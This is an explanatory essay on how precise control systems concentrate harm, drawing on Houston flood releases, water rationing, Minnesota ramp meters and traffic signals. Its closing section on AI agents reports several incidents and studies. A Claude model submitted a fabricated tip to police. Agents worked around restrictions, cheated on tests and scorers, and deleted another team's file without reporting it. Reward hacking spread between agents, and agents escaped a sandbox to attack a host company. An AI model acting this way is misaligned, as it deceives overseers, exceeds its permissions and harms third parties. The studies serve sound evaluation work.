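The Addicks and Barker dams, about 17 miles west of Houston, give the US Army Corps of Engineers very coarse control over a huge amount of water. Their reservoirs are normally dry. In a storm, the Corps closes the gates to protect the city, and water collects behind the dams. The Corps can vary how much each dam releases, but all of it flows into one stream, Buffalo Bayou, so the Corps cannot choose which streets along the bayou the water passes.

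Hurricane Harvey dropped about 32 to 35 inches of rain on the land that drains into the Addicks and Barker reservoirs in August 2017. In *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Control Reservoirs*, federal judge Smith (2026) wrote that the Corps kept the gates closed until its manual required it to open them. The manual required releases on a fixed schedule once the water passed 101 feet above sea level at Addicks or 95.7 feet at Barker and kept rising. Releases began around midnight on 28 August and reached a combined 13,800 cubic feet per second two days later. Flows above about 3,000 cubic feet per second put homes downstream at risk of flooding.

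The Corps had maps showing which properties would flood. The owners' expert concluded that 10 of the 12 properties in the test case would have stayed dry if the gates had remained closed, and the government's expert reached similar results for most of them. But closed gates would have made the flooding upstream deeper, longer and more extensive. The owners' expert also estimated that, with the gates closed, a flow of 5,700 cubic feet per second would have flooded other properties east and southeast of Addicks. The experts' results for the test properties show that the gate setting affected who was harmed, but not which setting would have done less damage overall.

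Lawyers for the downstream owners estimate that the releases affected nearly 10,000 homes and businesses (Natario, 2026, *Judge sides with homeowners downstream from reservoirs impacted during Hurricane Harvey*). The storm as a whole flooded more than 150,000 homes, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims (*In re Upstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Control Reservoirs v. USA*). A few gates can therefore concentrate harm on particular neighbourhoods without fine control, because the terrain determines where the water goes.

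Finer adjustment of the same gates would have helped little. At their peaks, the two reservoirs held about 389,000 acre-feet of water (an acre-foot covers an acre one foot deep). With no further inflow, draining that much would take about 65 days at 3,000 cubic feet per second, or about 14 days at 13,800. A slow release spares the homes downstream but leaves less room for the next storm and keeps the upstream land under water for longer. Only more storage, a larger channel or fewer homes in the way would remove that conflict.

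The flooding resulted from policy, not an accidental gap in the objective. In the 1940s, the Corps bought only part of the land that a very large storm would flood, because it expected the savings in interest to exceed the probable damage. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's opinion in *Ablan v. US* (2025), the Corps recognised that it would eventually have to flood the remaining land to protect areas downstream. The later rule for opening the gates moved some of the risk back downstream.

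The rule also used water level and speed of rise as proxies for danger to the dams. The Corps calculated that Addicks had no risk of failure below 111.6 feet, and the water peaked at 109.1, so the trigger of 101 feet looks too cautious in hindsight. But the most extreme forecast was 112 feet, a dam failure could have put 600,000 lives at risk, and the Corps was rebuilding the main outlets at the time. The owners argued that the government should pay for the land it flooded, though they never argued that opening the gates was unreasonable, and Smith agreed that it should pay.

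Residents had little chance to object to the policy in advance. After a flood in 2016, the Corps said publicly that it would not open the dams far enough to cause flooding downstream. The owners in the test case did not know about the release rule, and Corps staff could not recall ever telling the public that releases could flood them. The harm was therefore hard for residents to anticipate, even though the control was coarse and people operated the gates.

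### Farms at the end of a canal

Irrigation canals are a natural place to test the claim that precision reduces harm. Farms near the head of a canal can take water first, and farms at the far end get what remains. If workers set the gates by hand every few days, a farm near the head may take more than its share before anyone notices. Automated gates that measure the flow and adjust often could hold each farm to its allocation.

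A made-up canal with two farms shows how the result would depend on the objective. Suppose 100 units of water reach the first farm's gate, each farmer wants 60, and a tenth of the water that flows past the first farm leaks away before reaching the second.

| How the canal divides the water | First farm | Second farm | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First farm takes 80 | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| Most water delivered, up to 60 each | 60 | 36 | 96 |
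| Equal deliveries | 47.4 | 47.4 | 94.7 |

Limiting the first farm to its demand doubles the second farm's supply. Delivering equal amounts to both farms increases the second farm's supply further but wastes slightly more water. An operator who judged the system only by total deliveries would prefer the first row, where the first farm takes more than it needs. The second farm, like the solar homes at the end of a power line, is at a disadvantage because of its location, since more water is lost on the way to it.

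This is an argument about what automated gates make possible, not a field result. To test it on a working canal, researchers would need delivery records from before and after automation, in years with similar water supplies. The records would have to cover both ends of the canal, because average deliveries could improve while the last farms still received too little water.

### Water limits for single households

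Water utilities can also restrict one home at a time. In early 2004, Johannesburg began a project in Phiri, Soweto, to reduce severe water losses and non-payment. The city re-laid pipes and installed prepaid meters. Each household received 6 kilolitres of free water a month, and the meter then cut off the supply unless the household bought more. Lindiwe Mazibuko and four other residents challenged the allowance and the meters in court.

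The allowance was the same regardless of household size. Six kilolitres a month is about 200 litres a day, or 25 litres per person in a household of eight, the daily figure in the Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa's *City of Johannesburg v L Mazibuko* (2009). The court set a higher interim amount of 42 litres per person per day for residents on the city's register of poor households. It also held that the automatic cut-off was an unlawful discontinuation of supply, as ESCR-Net's *Lindiwe Mazibuko & Others v City of Johannesburg & Others* explains.

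If each person used 42 litres a day, a household of four would stay within the free allowance all month. A household of eight would use it up on the 18th day and then have to pay or go without for the remaining 12. Both homes get the same allowance, so any shortage falls on large families who cannot afford more water.

Later in 2009, the Constitutional Court of South Africa overturned the appeal court's decision and found the city's policy reasonable. The policy had reduced very large water losses, most consumers in the area had accepted it, and the city kept it under constant review. The Constitutional Court noted that the city also had other people to serve, since about a tenth of households had no clean tap within 200 metres.

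The size of the allowance was therefore a deliberate policy, which the city defended through three courts. Counting households instead of people was part of that policy if the city knowingly accepted that large families would run short, but it was the wrong measure if the city meant to give everyone enough. With a meter at each house, the city could give larger families a larger allowance, but only if it knew how many people lived there.

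The court's reasons, lower losses and majority acceptance, describe the area as a whole. They do not show how the scheme distributed harm, including how many homes ran dry, for how many days, and how many people lived in them.

Some Californian water districts have used a milder tool, the flow restrictor, against heavy users during drought. This small fitting limits how fast water can flow into a home, much as Eskom's 10-ampere setting limits electricity. At one gallon a minute, a home could still draw up to 1,440 gallons a day. That rate is enough for drinking, cooking and a slow shower, but not for running several sprinklers at once.

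During a shortage, a district may deliberately restrict homes that water large lawns, sparing neighbours who have already cut back. But its proxy for lawn watering is total metered use, which can also be high because of a hidden leak or a crowded house. The district's total savings would not reveal which homes were restricted by mistake, so it would have to check why each restricted home had used so much water.

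## Field records from road traffic

Traffic averages can hide the people who lose out, as a water district's total savings can. But road researchers have a kind of evidence that utilities almost never get, because Minnesota switched off an entire traffic control system for nearly eight weeks in autumn 2000 to see what would happen.

### How the Minneapolis-St Paul ramp meters worked

A ramp meter is a traffic light on the entrance ramp to a freeway. It releases cars a few seconds apart so that they don't merge in bunches, and holds some back to keep the total flow just below the level at which a bottleneck jams. In 2000, the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) had about 430 meters on 210 miles of freeway around Minneapolis and St Paul.

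Michalopoulos, Hourdos and Xin (2005), in *Evaluation and Improvement of the Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm Through Microscopic Simulation*, describe the program that set the meters' timing. It divided each freeway into zones that ended at a bottleneck, and tried to balance the traffic entering and leaving each zone:

metered entries = exits + bottleneck capacity + spare room − traffic from upstream and unmetered ramps

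Suppose 4,300 cars an hour enter a zone from upstream and unmetered ramps, 1,500 leave by its exits, and the bottleneck can carry 4,000. If the zone has no spare room, its meters can admit a total of 1,200 cars an hour. If 1,500 drivers an hour want to enter through the metered ramps, the queues grow by 300 cars an hour, and the equation does not limit their length. A second calculation checked for congestion just downstream of each ramp, and the meter used the lower of the two rates.

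*Metering Motoring* (2014), a history by the transport researcher David Levinson published on Streets.mn, reports that some drivers were waiting more than 20 minutes at ramp meters by the late 1990s. Levinson writes that the engineers did not regard ramp delay as an important measure. In 1999 the chief ramp meter engineer told a newspaper that he would encourage drivers with no faster alternative to "change jobs or change houses".

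This looks like the narrow-scope error, since the program counted traffic on the freeway but not the queues on the ramps. The engineers believed that a faster freeway saved drivers more time than they lost on the ramps, in which case leaving out the queues would make little difference to the total. State legislators were unconvinced and ordered a trial.

### What happened when the meters went off

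The consultants who ran the trial collected data, mainly on four freeway corridors, for five weeks with the meters on. They then turned the meters off, gave drivers a week to adjust, and collected data for another five weeks. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) reports that without meters, freeway traffic volume fell by 9% and throughput in the busiest conditions by 14%. A trip of about nine miles took roughly 2.5 minutes (22%) longer, and travel times were almost twice as unpredictable.

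Crashes at peak times on the metered freeways rose from 261 to 476. Some of that increase was seasonal, because days get shorter and the weather gets worse in late autumn. The consultants expected 377 crashes based on the pattern in 1998 and 1999, so they attributed a 26% increase to the shutdown. Two years is little data for that seasonal correction, but studies of meters elsewhere found effects of a similar size.

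The meters had added an average of 2.3 minutes at the ramp. Cambridge Systematics calculated that in the average corridor, metering saved freeway traffic about 590 vehicle-hours per peak period but delayed ramp traffic by 516. That net saving disappears if a minute in a ramp queue is even 15% worse than a minute of driving. Drivers do seem to find waiting worse than its actual length implies, since those surveyed typically reported waits of five to six minutes.

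The case for the meters therefore rests mainly on preventing unexpected delays and crashes. The consultants valued metering at $40 million a year, about five times the cost of the region's whole congestion management system. Shorter average travel times made up only 0.6% of that sum. Avoiding unexpected delays was worth $25 million and avoiding crashes $18 million, while extra fuel use subtracted $8 million.

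The balance also differed greatly between corridors. The table gives average effects in minutes per vehicle, calculated from the trial's measurements.

| Corridor and peak period | Saved on the freeway | Added at the ramp | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-494 southbound, morning | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| I-94 westbound, morning | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| I-35E southbound, morning | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| I-94 eastbound, afternoon | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
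| I-94 westbound, afternoon | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| I-35E northbound, afternoon | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| I-35W northbound, morning | 0.8 | 3.1 | −2.3 |
| I-494 northbound, afternoon | 1.3 | 3.7 | −2.4 |

In three of the eight cases, a driver who waited at an average ramp and then drove the length of the test section lost time because of the meters. Drivers on longer trips would have done better, and the average freeway trip was more than twice as long as a test section. But only 54% of peak travellers in the corridors routinely encountered a working meter. The rest used carpool bypass lanes or joined the freeway where there was no active meter, so they benefited from faster traffic without queuing. They were like the Texans who kept their power because they shared a circuit with a hospital.

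The trial partly supports both sides of the argument about precision. Controlling individual ramps made the freeway system safer, more predictable and slightly faster, even though the objective ignored a real burden. That burden fell on particular drivers, as the concentration claim predicts. The trial fits the detection claim less well, because people stuck in a queue every morning knew exactly what was delaying them, and they complained until the legislature acted.

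These results do not isolate the effect of granularity, because the trial compared meters with no meters. Switching the meters off removed both the state's authority over who entered the freeway and its ability to treat each ramp separately. A test of granularity would have compared separately timed ramps with ramps that all released cars at the same rate.

### A limit on waiting, and its price

About 70% of corridor users surveyed during the shutdown wanted changes to the metering system, most commonly shorter waits. About 20% wanted the meters gone for good, and about 10% wanted the old system back. MnDOT turned the meters back on in December 2000 at their fastest rate while it worked on a new program, which it began to introduce in 2002.

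The new program still tries to protect the freeway, but with a limit on waiting of four minutes at local ramps and two minutes at ramps that connect freeways. It estimates the number of cars in each queue and calculates a minimum release rate:

minimum release rate = cars in the queue / longest permitted wait

With 20 cars in the queue and a four-minute wait limit, the meter must release at least 300 cars an hour, or one every 12 seconds, whatever is happening on the freeway. According to MnDOT (2009), state law requires the four-minute limit.

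Michalopoulos and colleagues simulated the old and new programs on Highway 169, using traffic from an afternoon during the shutdown. These are the waits at five of its 17 metered ramps, in minutes:

| Ramp | Average wait, old | Average wait, new | Longest wait, old | Longest wait, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway 55 westbound | 9.9 | 0.2 | 22.2 | 0.6 |
| Betty Crocker Drive | 7.5 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 1.0 |
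| I-394 westbound | 4.7 | 0.3 | 9.3 | 1.8 |
| Highway 7 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Cedar Lake Road | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Under the old program, drivers joining the freeway at Highway 55 waited on average about 60 times as long as those joining at Cedar Lake Road. The new program cut total ramp delay by 81%, but the remaining delay was more concentrated. Highway 7 alone accounted for 31% of it, compared with 18% for the worst ramp under the old program. As with the repeated power shutoffs at Big Bend, nearly everyone can be better off when the total is much smaller, even if one place bears a larger share of it.

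The limit on waiting time failed at three ramps, including Highway 7, where the longest wait was almost twice the maximum. The program cannot measure the whole queue, so it estimates the length from the meter's recent release rate and assumes some extra demand when cars back up past the last detector. A limit protects people less reliably when the system measures the limited quantity poorly. The incomplete register of medical customers caused the same problem.

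In simulations of six afternoons on two freeways, the new program reduced ramp delay by 63% to 81% but increased total delay for all drivers by 31% to 133%. For each hour of delay it removed from the ramps, it added more than an hour on the freeway. On four of the six afternoons, total delay was higher than with no meters at all. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for one driver to wait 20 minutes than for 20 drivers to each lose one minute. Minnesotans, through their legislature, appear to have considered the single long wait much worse.

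There is less field evidence on the change. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) summarises a follow-up study in which support for a complete shutdown fell from 21% of commuters in 2000 to about 14% in 2001. The department also reports that freeway speeds were 5% to 10% lower in 2001 than in 2000. Faster-changing meters probably explain part of that drop, but growing traffic could too, and the study ended before the new program was running. When the meters were 50 years old, the Star Tribune's *Early adopter* reported that MnDOT had done no comprehensive study since.

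### Who gains from metering

Ramp metering favours long trips, because a driver waits once and then benefits for the rest of the trip. *Evaluating Effectiveness of Ramp Meters* (Levinson and Zhang, 2004) found that on Highway 169, trips of more than three exits gained from the meters and shorter ones lost. People who live far from the centre make more of the long trips, and in the official survey they were the most likely to say that traffic had got worse while the meters were off. According to Cambridge Systematics, Detroit responded to concerns about fairness by metering ramps near the city centre only in the off-peak direction.

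The delay figures omit some of the people who lose from ramp metering. In *Estimation of Demand Response to Ramp Metering*, Zhang and Levinson used traffic counts from the trial to show that meters lead people to put off short, non-work trips until the meters are off. Someone who postpones a shopping trip by two hours adds nothing to the measured ramp delay.

In Levinson, Zhang and Sheikh's *Measuring the Equity and Efficiency of Ramp Meters* (2004), the most efficient way to run the meters was also the least equitable. They proposed minimising weighted travel time instead of plain travel time. Zhang and Levinson's *Balancing Efficiency and Equity of Ramp Meters* shows that, under certain assumptions, this is the same as giving ramp delay a weight that varies with the length of the wait. Some experimental traffic signals use a similar idea, penalising each extra second of waiting more heavily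 than the last.

Metering can be efficient without being unfair, though. Riehl, Alami Badissi and colleagues (2026) simulated the A10 ring road around Amsterdam in *C-EQ-ALINEA*. ALINEA, a standard metering method, lets in more cars when the road just past the ramp is emptier than a target level, and fewer when it is fuller. Compared with no meters, it cut the average delay across ramps from 283 seconds per vehicle to 179. Delays fell at all 11 ramps in the comparison, and the average at the worst-off ramp fell from 550 seconds to 330. This is probably because drivers at some ramps faced very long delays without metering, so relieving the congestion helped them most.

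Riehl and colleagues' own version, in which neighbouring ramps share information, lowered the average to 125 seconds. But about 9% fewer vehicles entered the simulated road than with no control. If some of the missing vehicles were waiting outside it, the average leaves out their delay. Riehl, Künstler and colleagues (2026), in *Distributive Perimetral Queue Balancing Mechanisms*, found a similar pattern when they simulated limits on traffic entering San Francisco's financial district. Ordinary control reduced total delay and could also make delays fairer between entry points. Balancing the queues made them fairer still.

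### Navigation apps and quiet streets

The Minnesota trial collected almost no data on the drivers who left the freeways when the meters were off. Each corridor's freeway lost about 1,300 vehicles per peak period, but traffic on the parallel main roads hardly changed. The consultants concluded that the missing drivers had probably travelled earlier or later, or had used local streets where nobody was counting traffic.

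Navigation apps routinely send drivers down side streets. A roadside sign or radio bulletin gives every driver the same message, while an app can send one car down a side street and keep the next on the highway. The app usually calculates the fastest route for its user, without considering the people who live along it.

A simple model shows how the gains and losses might divide. Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour use a highway that takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars, so each trip takes 20 minutes. A parallel residential street takes 12.5 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars diverted onto it. Once drivers learn about the street, they switch until neither route is faster, which happens when 250 cars an hour use the street. Every trip then takes 17.5 minutes, and the drivers save a total of 2,500 minutes an hour.

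Suppose 50 residents an hour also drive the length of that street. Each takes five minutes longer, for a total of 250 minutes. Counting only time, the app has done ten times as much good as harm. But each resident loses twice as much time as each driver gains, and a car now passes the houses every 12 seconds. Travel times don't measure the noise or the danger to a child crossing the road.

Towns have responded with turn bans, speed humps and closures. In the best-known case, Leonia, New Jersey, a town near the George Washington Bridge, began closing about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour in January 2018. A judge struck down the original ordinance later that year. If the mapping company records such measures, they affect the app's routes as well as drivers' behavior, because the app can no longer send drivers down a closed street. They can also push traffic into the next town.

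A route objective can be wrong even if drivers have a right to use the streets it sends them down. A city may be content for 20 people an hour to use a shortcut and still not want 250 to. Drivers and app companies can reasonably argue that the streets are public, that commuters paid for them too, and that residents of a quiet road have no special right to keep it quiet. They can add that nobody has to follow an app's advice, and that local drivers used shortcuts long before smartphones. On this view, the app has merely given everyone knowledge that only locals used to have.

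The argument from free choice would also be weaker for a fleet of self-driving cars, where one company chooses all the routes. Gilbert (2021) argues in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* that no one could call such a fleet's performance good until it monitored proxies for its wider effects and included them among its targets. He also doubts that designers can specify the right values in advance, because a new transport system changes how people use roads. The route objective might therefore need revising after the cars arrive.

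It is hard to measure how much traffic the apps themselves have moved. They spread gradually and almost everywhere at once, so there is no single date for comparing traffic before and after, as there was with Minnesota's switch-off. Congestion was also often growing over the same years. A town would need side-street counts from before and after a change that affected only some of those streets, such as a closure. Many towns have no earlier counts because those streets were quiet.

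### Adaptive traffic signals

Adaptive signals adjust their timing to the traffic that detectors measure. The developers of one such system, Surtrac, reported that a 2012 pilot at nine Pittsburgh intersections cut travel times by about 25% and waiting by about 40%. They measured this by driving set routes before and after the change, so the results cover drivers on those routes but not pedestrians.

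More recent systems use AI to suggest signal timings without new roadside equipment. Google's Green Light, which cities on several continents were using by 2025, analyses driving patterns from Google Maps and recommends changes that city engineers can accept or reject. Google says early figures indicate up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at intersections. These figures describe the best cases, not the average, and the stop count covers only vehicles, so it would not include a pedestrian's extra half-minute wait.

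Such a wait is easy to create by accident. Suppose pedestrians can start to cross for 20 seconds in every signal cycle, and a new plan lengthens the cycle from 80 seconds to 120 to help the main road. For people who arrive at random, the average wait rises from 22.5 seconds to about 42. If 600 drivers an hour save five seconds each and 100 pedestrians lose 19, drivers save more time in total than pedestrians lose, even though each pedestrian loses nearly four times as much as each driver saves. A report on vehicle delay would show only the drivers' gain.

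If a side street gets a green light only when a sensor in the road detects a vehicle, a cyclist the sensor misses may have to wait until a car arrives. Making the signal respond more quickly would not help, because the sensor has not detected the cyclist.

The evidence on side streets is mixed. In *FairSCOSCA* (2026), a research comparison of signal controllers, an adaptive controller had lower average delays than a fixed cycle and spread them more evenly. But drivers from side roads had longer delays than those from the main road under every controller, including the fixed cycle, so the adaptive signals did not create the inequality. Adding a fairness feature reduced the side-road drivers' disadvantage with only slight changes for everyone else. A city that reports only main-road travel times would not learn whether its new signals had reduced this disadvantage or increased it.

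### What a before-and-after study can establish

The Minnesota trial was unusually strong because it removed the meters all at once and measured the ramps as well as the freeway. Still, it could not fully separate the effect of the meters from that of autumn, and it lasted five weeks, which is too short for people to change where they live or work. A typical signal study is weaker because cities often retime the signals that draw the most complaints. Congestion varies from month to month, so some of those intersections would have improved anyway.

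Cities could run better trials at little cost, because a signal can switch between timing plans in software. Engineers could switch between the old and new plans week by week, in a random order, so that differences in season and weather would tend to cancel out. They could also add a third plan that used the same detectors and objective but gave every signal in the area one shared setting. This would let them measure the effect of granularity itself, which the Minnesota trial could not do. The counts would have to include people on foot, on bicycles and on side streets, or the experiment would leave out the same people as the objective and fail to detect the omission.

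## Tests and incidents involving AI agents with many tools

A researcher can take a tool away from an AI agent by editing a line of text, whereas Minnesota needed a vote of its legislature to switch off the ramp meters. Agents should therefore be the easiest controllers to use for testing the claims about precision. Three sets of tests from 2026 varied the model, its instructions, and whether it could see other agents' work, but not its tools.

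### What a tool has in common with a switch

An agent works in a loop much like a controller's, using tools as its actuators. If a utility gives an agent a tool that can disconnect any customer by number, that tool is as fine-grained as a smart meter's switch.

The number of tools is an even worse guide to granularity than the number of devices on a grid. That single disconnection tool can cut off 100,000 households if the agent has their customer numbers, and a programmer could split it into 100,000 tools without changing what the agent can do. A web browser is also a single tool, yet an agent can use it to fill in forms on a vast number of websites. In Wang and Huang's theorem, the work of checking an agent grows with the square of the number of tools. The theorem is therefore hard to apply, because that number depends on how a programmer packaged them.

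The size of the unit a tool acts on is a better measure of granularity. A tool that edits one customer's record is finer-grained than one that can only replace the whole customer database. The coarser tool can do more damage in one call, but somebody is also more likely to notice the damage.

As on a grid, speed matters because it determines how much can change between checks. An agent that takes five seconds per disconnection can disconnect 720 households in an hour. If a supervisor reads the log once a day, the agent could disconnect 17,280 households between readings.

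A company can also run many copies of an agent at once. Fifty copies would disconnect 36,000 households an hour, even with each acting on one household at a time. Copies share the same training and usually the same instructions, so a misunderstanding in one is likely to occur in the others. Fifty electricians working from a mistaken list would share its errors too, but one of them might know a family on the list and notice the mistake.

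### Where the comparison weakens

An engineer can read a load-shedding program's objective as a formula. An AI agent's goals come partly from training, in which developers reward a model based on ratings by people, ratings by other AI models, or automatic checks such as software tests. Wang and colleagues describe all three as ways of compressing what people want into a score. Different behaviours can then earn the same score. For example, a grader that cannot tell a valid proof from a fabricated one gives both the same mark, and training may favour whichever is easier to produce.

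The user then adds instructions in ordinary language, which the model has to interpret. When an agent does something harmful, the error may lie in the training, the instructions or the interpretation, and it is often hard to tell which.

Being able to read ordinary language also gives agents an advantage. The program in the invented city had only past electricity purchases to go on. An agent with the same task might read in a customer's file that somebody uses an oxygen machine, and ask a supervisor what to do or refuse to disconnect the home, which no valve or relay can do. This example doesn't show how often agents do so in practice.

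The argument from nested sets also fits agents less well because it assumes that a controller chooses from a known list of actions. An agent can combine its tools in ways nobody considered when granting them, so the people in charge may not know what its options are.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several such cases from the company's own tests and everyday use of its Claude models. Anthropic sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

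Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a blog post that quotes Anthropic's account, describes the best-documented case. Anthropic had asked a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

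Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. In the company's words, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions." This is a narrow-scope error in instructions written in English, because each prohibition was sensible but the list left out an ordinary action that could do harm on this page.

The tip did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that police found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic judged that all the cases it had found in the four groups had minimal impact, and rated them well below the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. But the possible harm was serious, though limited to one case. If detectives had believed the tip, they would have wasted time,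 raised a family's hopes, and perhaps questioned someone who lived on that street.

The case gives some support to the detection claim. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and the police learned of it 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". An agent that had taken the whole website offline would probably have attracted attention within hours. However, a spam filter had already made the tip harmless by checking what arrived, and this did not require anyone to know who had sent it.

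It is not clear that the agent's precision caused the tip. The model had a browser that could both read pages and submit forms. A read-only browser would have prevented the tip by reducing the agent's authority, without changing the size of the unit it could act on. Anthropic would also have had to divide the permission to use the web into smaller parts. Dividing permissions more finely gives people more precise control over the agent, which is different from giving the agent more precise control over the world.

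Most of the other cases followed a different pattern, which Anthropic calls "persistence". When the model could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent's ability to stop and ask is therefore a weak protection if training has taught it to finish its tasks. Anthropic has since said it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

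Anthropic chose which cases to publish and withheld the names of the organisations involved. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a wider but less reliable collection. It gathers 3,607 unverified user complaints about agents from public posts and uses a language model to sort them by type and severity.

| Severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
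| Minor, recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

About one report in six described a destructive action, such as a deletion, while only 6% fell under reward hacking. These shares don't measure the risk of using an agent, because people rarely post about tasks that went well and may post about trivial faults when irritated. The categories also leave out how finely the agent's tools could act. A researcher could sort the reports by the smallest unit the agent could change, but to estimate risk would still need to know how many agents with such tools caused no trouble.

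### Cheating on the same 25 scenarios

In a staged test, researchers know how many runs went well. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan published in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Each of the 20 models tested gets a score, which is its share of cheating runs averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

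| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models that anyone can download scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The highest score in the table is nearly 80 times the lowest. Small differences between scores are less meaningful because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

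All the models faced the same scenarios, so the spread in scores reflects differences between the models. A utility's choice of model could therefore matter a great deal, whatever tools it uses. But Gray Swan did not compare versions of the same scenario with finer and coarser tools, so the scores don't show whether more precise tools increase cheating, reduce it or make no difference.

The scores also measure how often an agent cheats, but not how much harm it does or to whom. One of Gray Swan's examples resembles the invented city. An agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. If the agent had only been able to empty the whole area, every team would have lost its files, but someone might have objected to the plan in advance. Because it could delete a single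 file, only one team lost a file. Whether that is better depends on what the other files were worth. With a correct objective, the agent could have used the same tool to delete something nobody needed.

An average over scenarios can also hide this kind of concentration. A score of 4% could mean that an agent cheats occasionally in all 25 scenarios, or that it cheats every time in one and never in the others. A utility would need to know which, especially if the one bad scenario resembled its own work. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps distinguish these cases.

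Newer models sometimes cheat less. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, while the earlier Opus 5 scored 14.1%. This is closer to the SpecBench result, in which stronger coding agents did better on hidden tests, than to the traffic experiments, in which larger networks often exploited a wrong reward. But developers have been training specifically against cheating, so the drop may have little to do with capability.

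### The same tasks with different instructions

To isolate the effect of instructions, Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions. He had each of the 1,518 runs audited for cheating. Some models had looked up published solutions instead of working them out.

With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% honestly. All but one model cheated at least once. Kouremetis then told the models to solve the exercises legitimately and not to search for the answer. In the strictest version, he listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

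A sentence of plain English can therefore correct much of an agent's behaviour, which is far easier than retraining a traffic controller with a new objective. However, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more under a stricter prompt. The remaining cheating shifted towards a method that the first warning had not mentioned, so a list of prohibitions has the same weakness here as it had in Philadelphia.

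The results also show the importance of checking logs for cheating. Kouremetis notes that NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. The difference may come partly from the models and the setup, but no one could have detected any cheating from a pass rate alone, just as no one could detect a flooded basement from South Bend's overflow totals.

The agents kept the same tools throughout. A study of precision could use a similar design, but keep the instructions fixed and vary the tools.

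### When agents see each other's cheating

Agents that share a workspace can read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on the effects of this, using six leading models and 20,111 agents. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results. The agents worked on tasks with an automated check that they could pass by cheating.

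When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any earlier work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% went on to cheat. When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, most agents copied it even when it was labelled as rejected. In a version where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated afterwards.

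The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a problem with nothing to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This risk comes from having many agents that communicate with each other, and it would exist with coarse tools as well. It also spreads harm instead of concentrating it. Suppose a utility assigns one agent to each street, and the agents learn from each other to close complaints without investigating them. The total loss rises, but it falls on more people instead of on a few. The utility might notice sooner, since hundreds of customers with the same complaint attract more attention than one.

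A similar incident happened in July 2026, outside a planned study of copying. During a cybersecurity test, agents from OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The agents had the wrong objective, a high score, and the incident became serious because so many of them could reach things they should not have. Nothing in Faisal's account suggests that it mattered how fine-grained their tools were.

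### Agents that operate infrastructure

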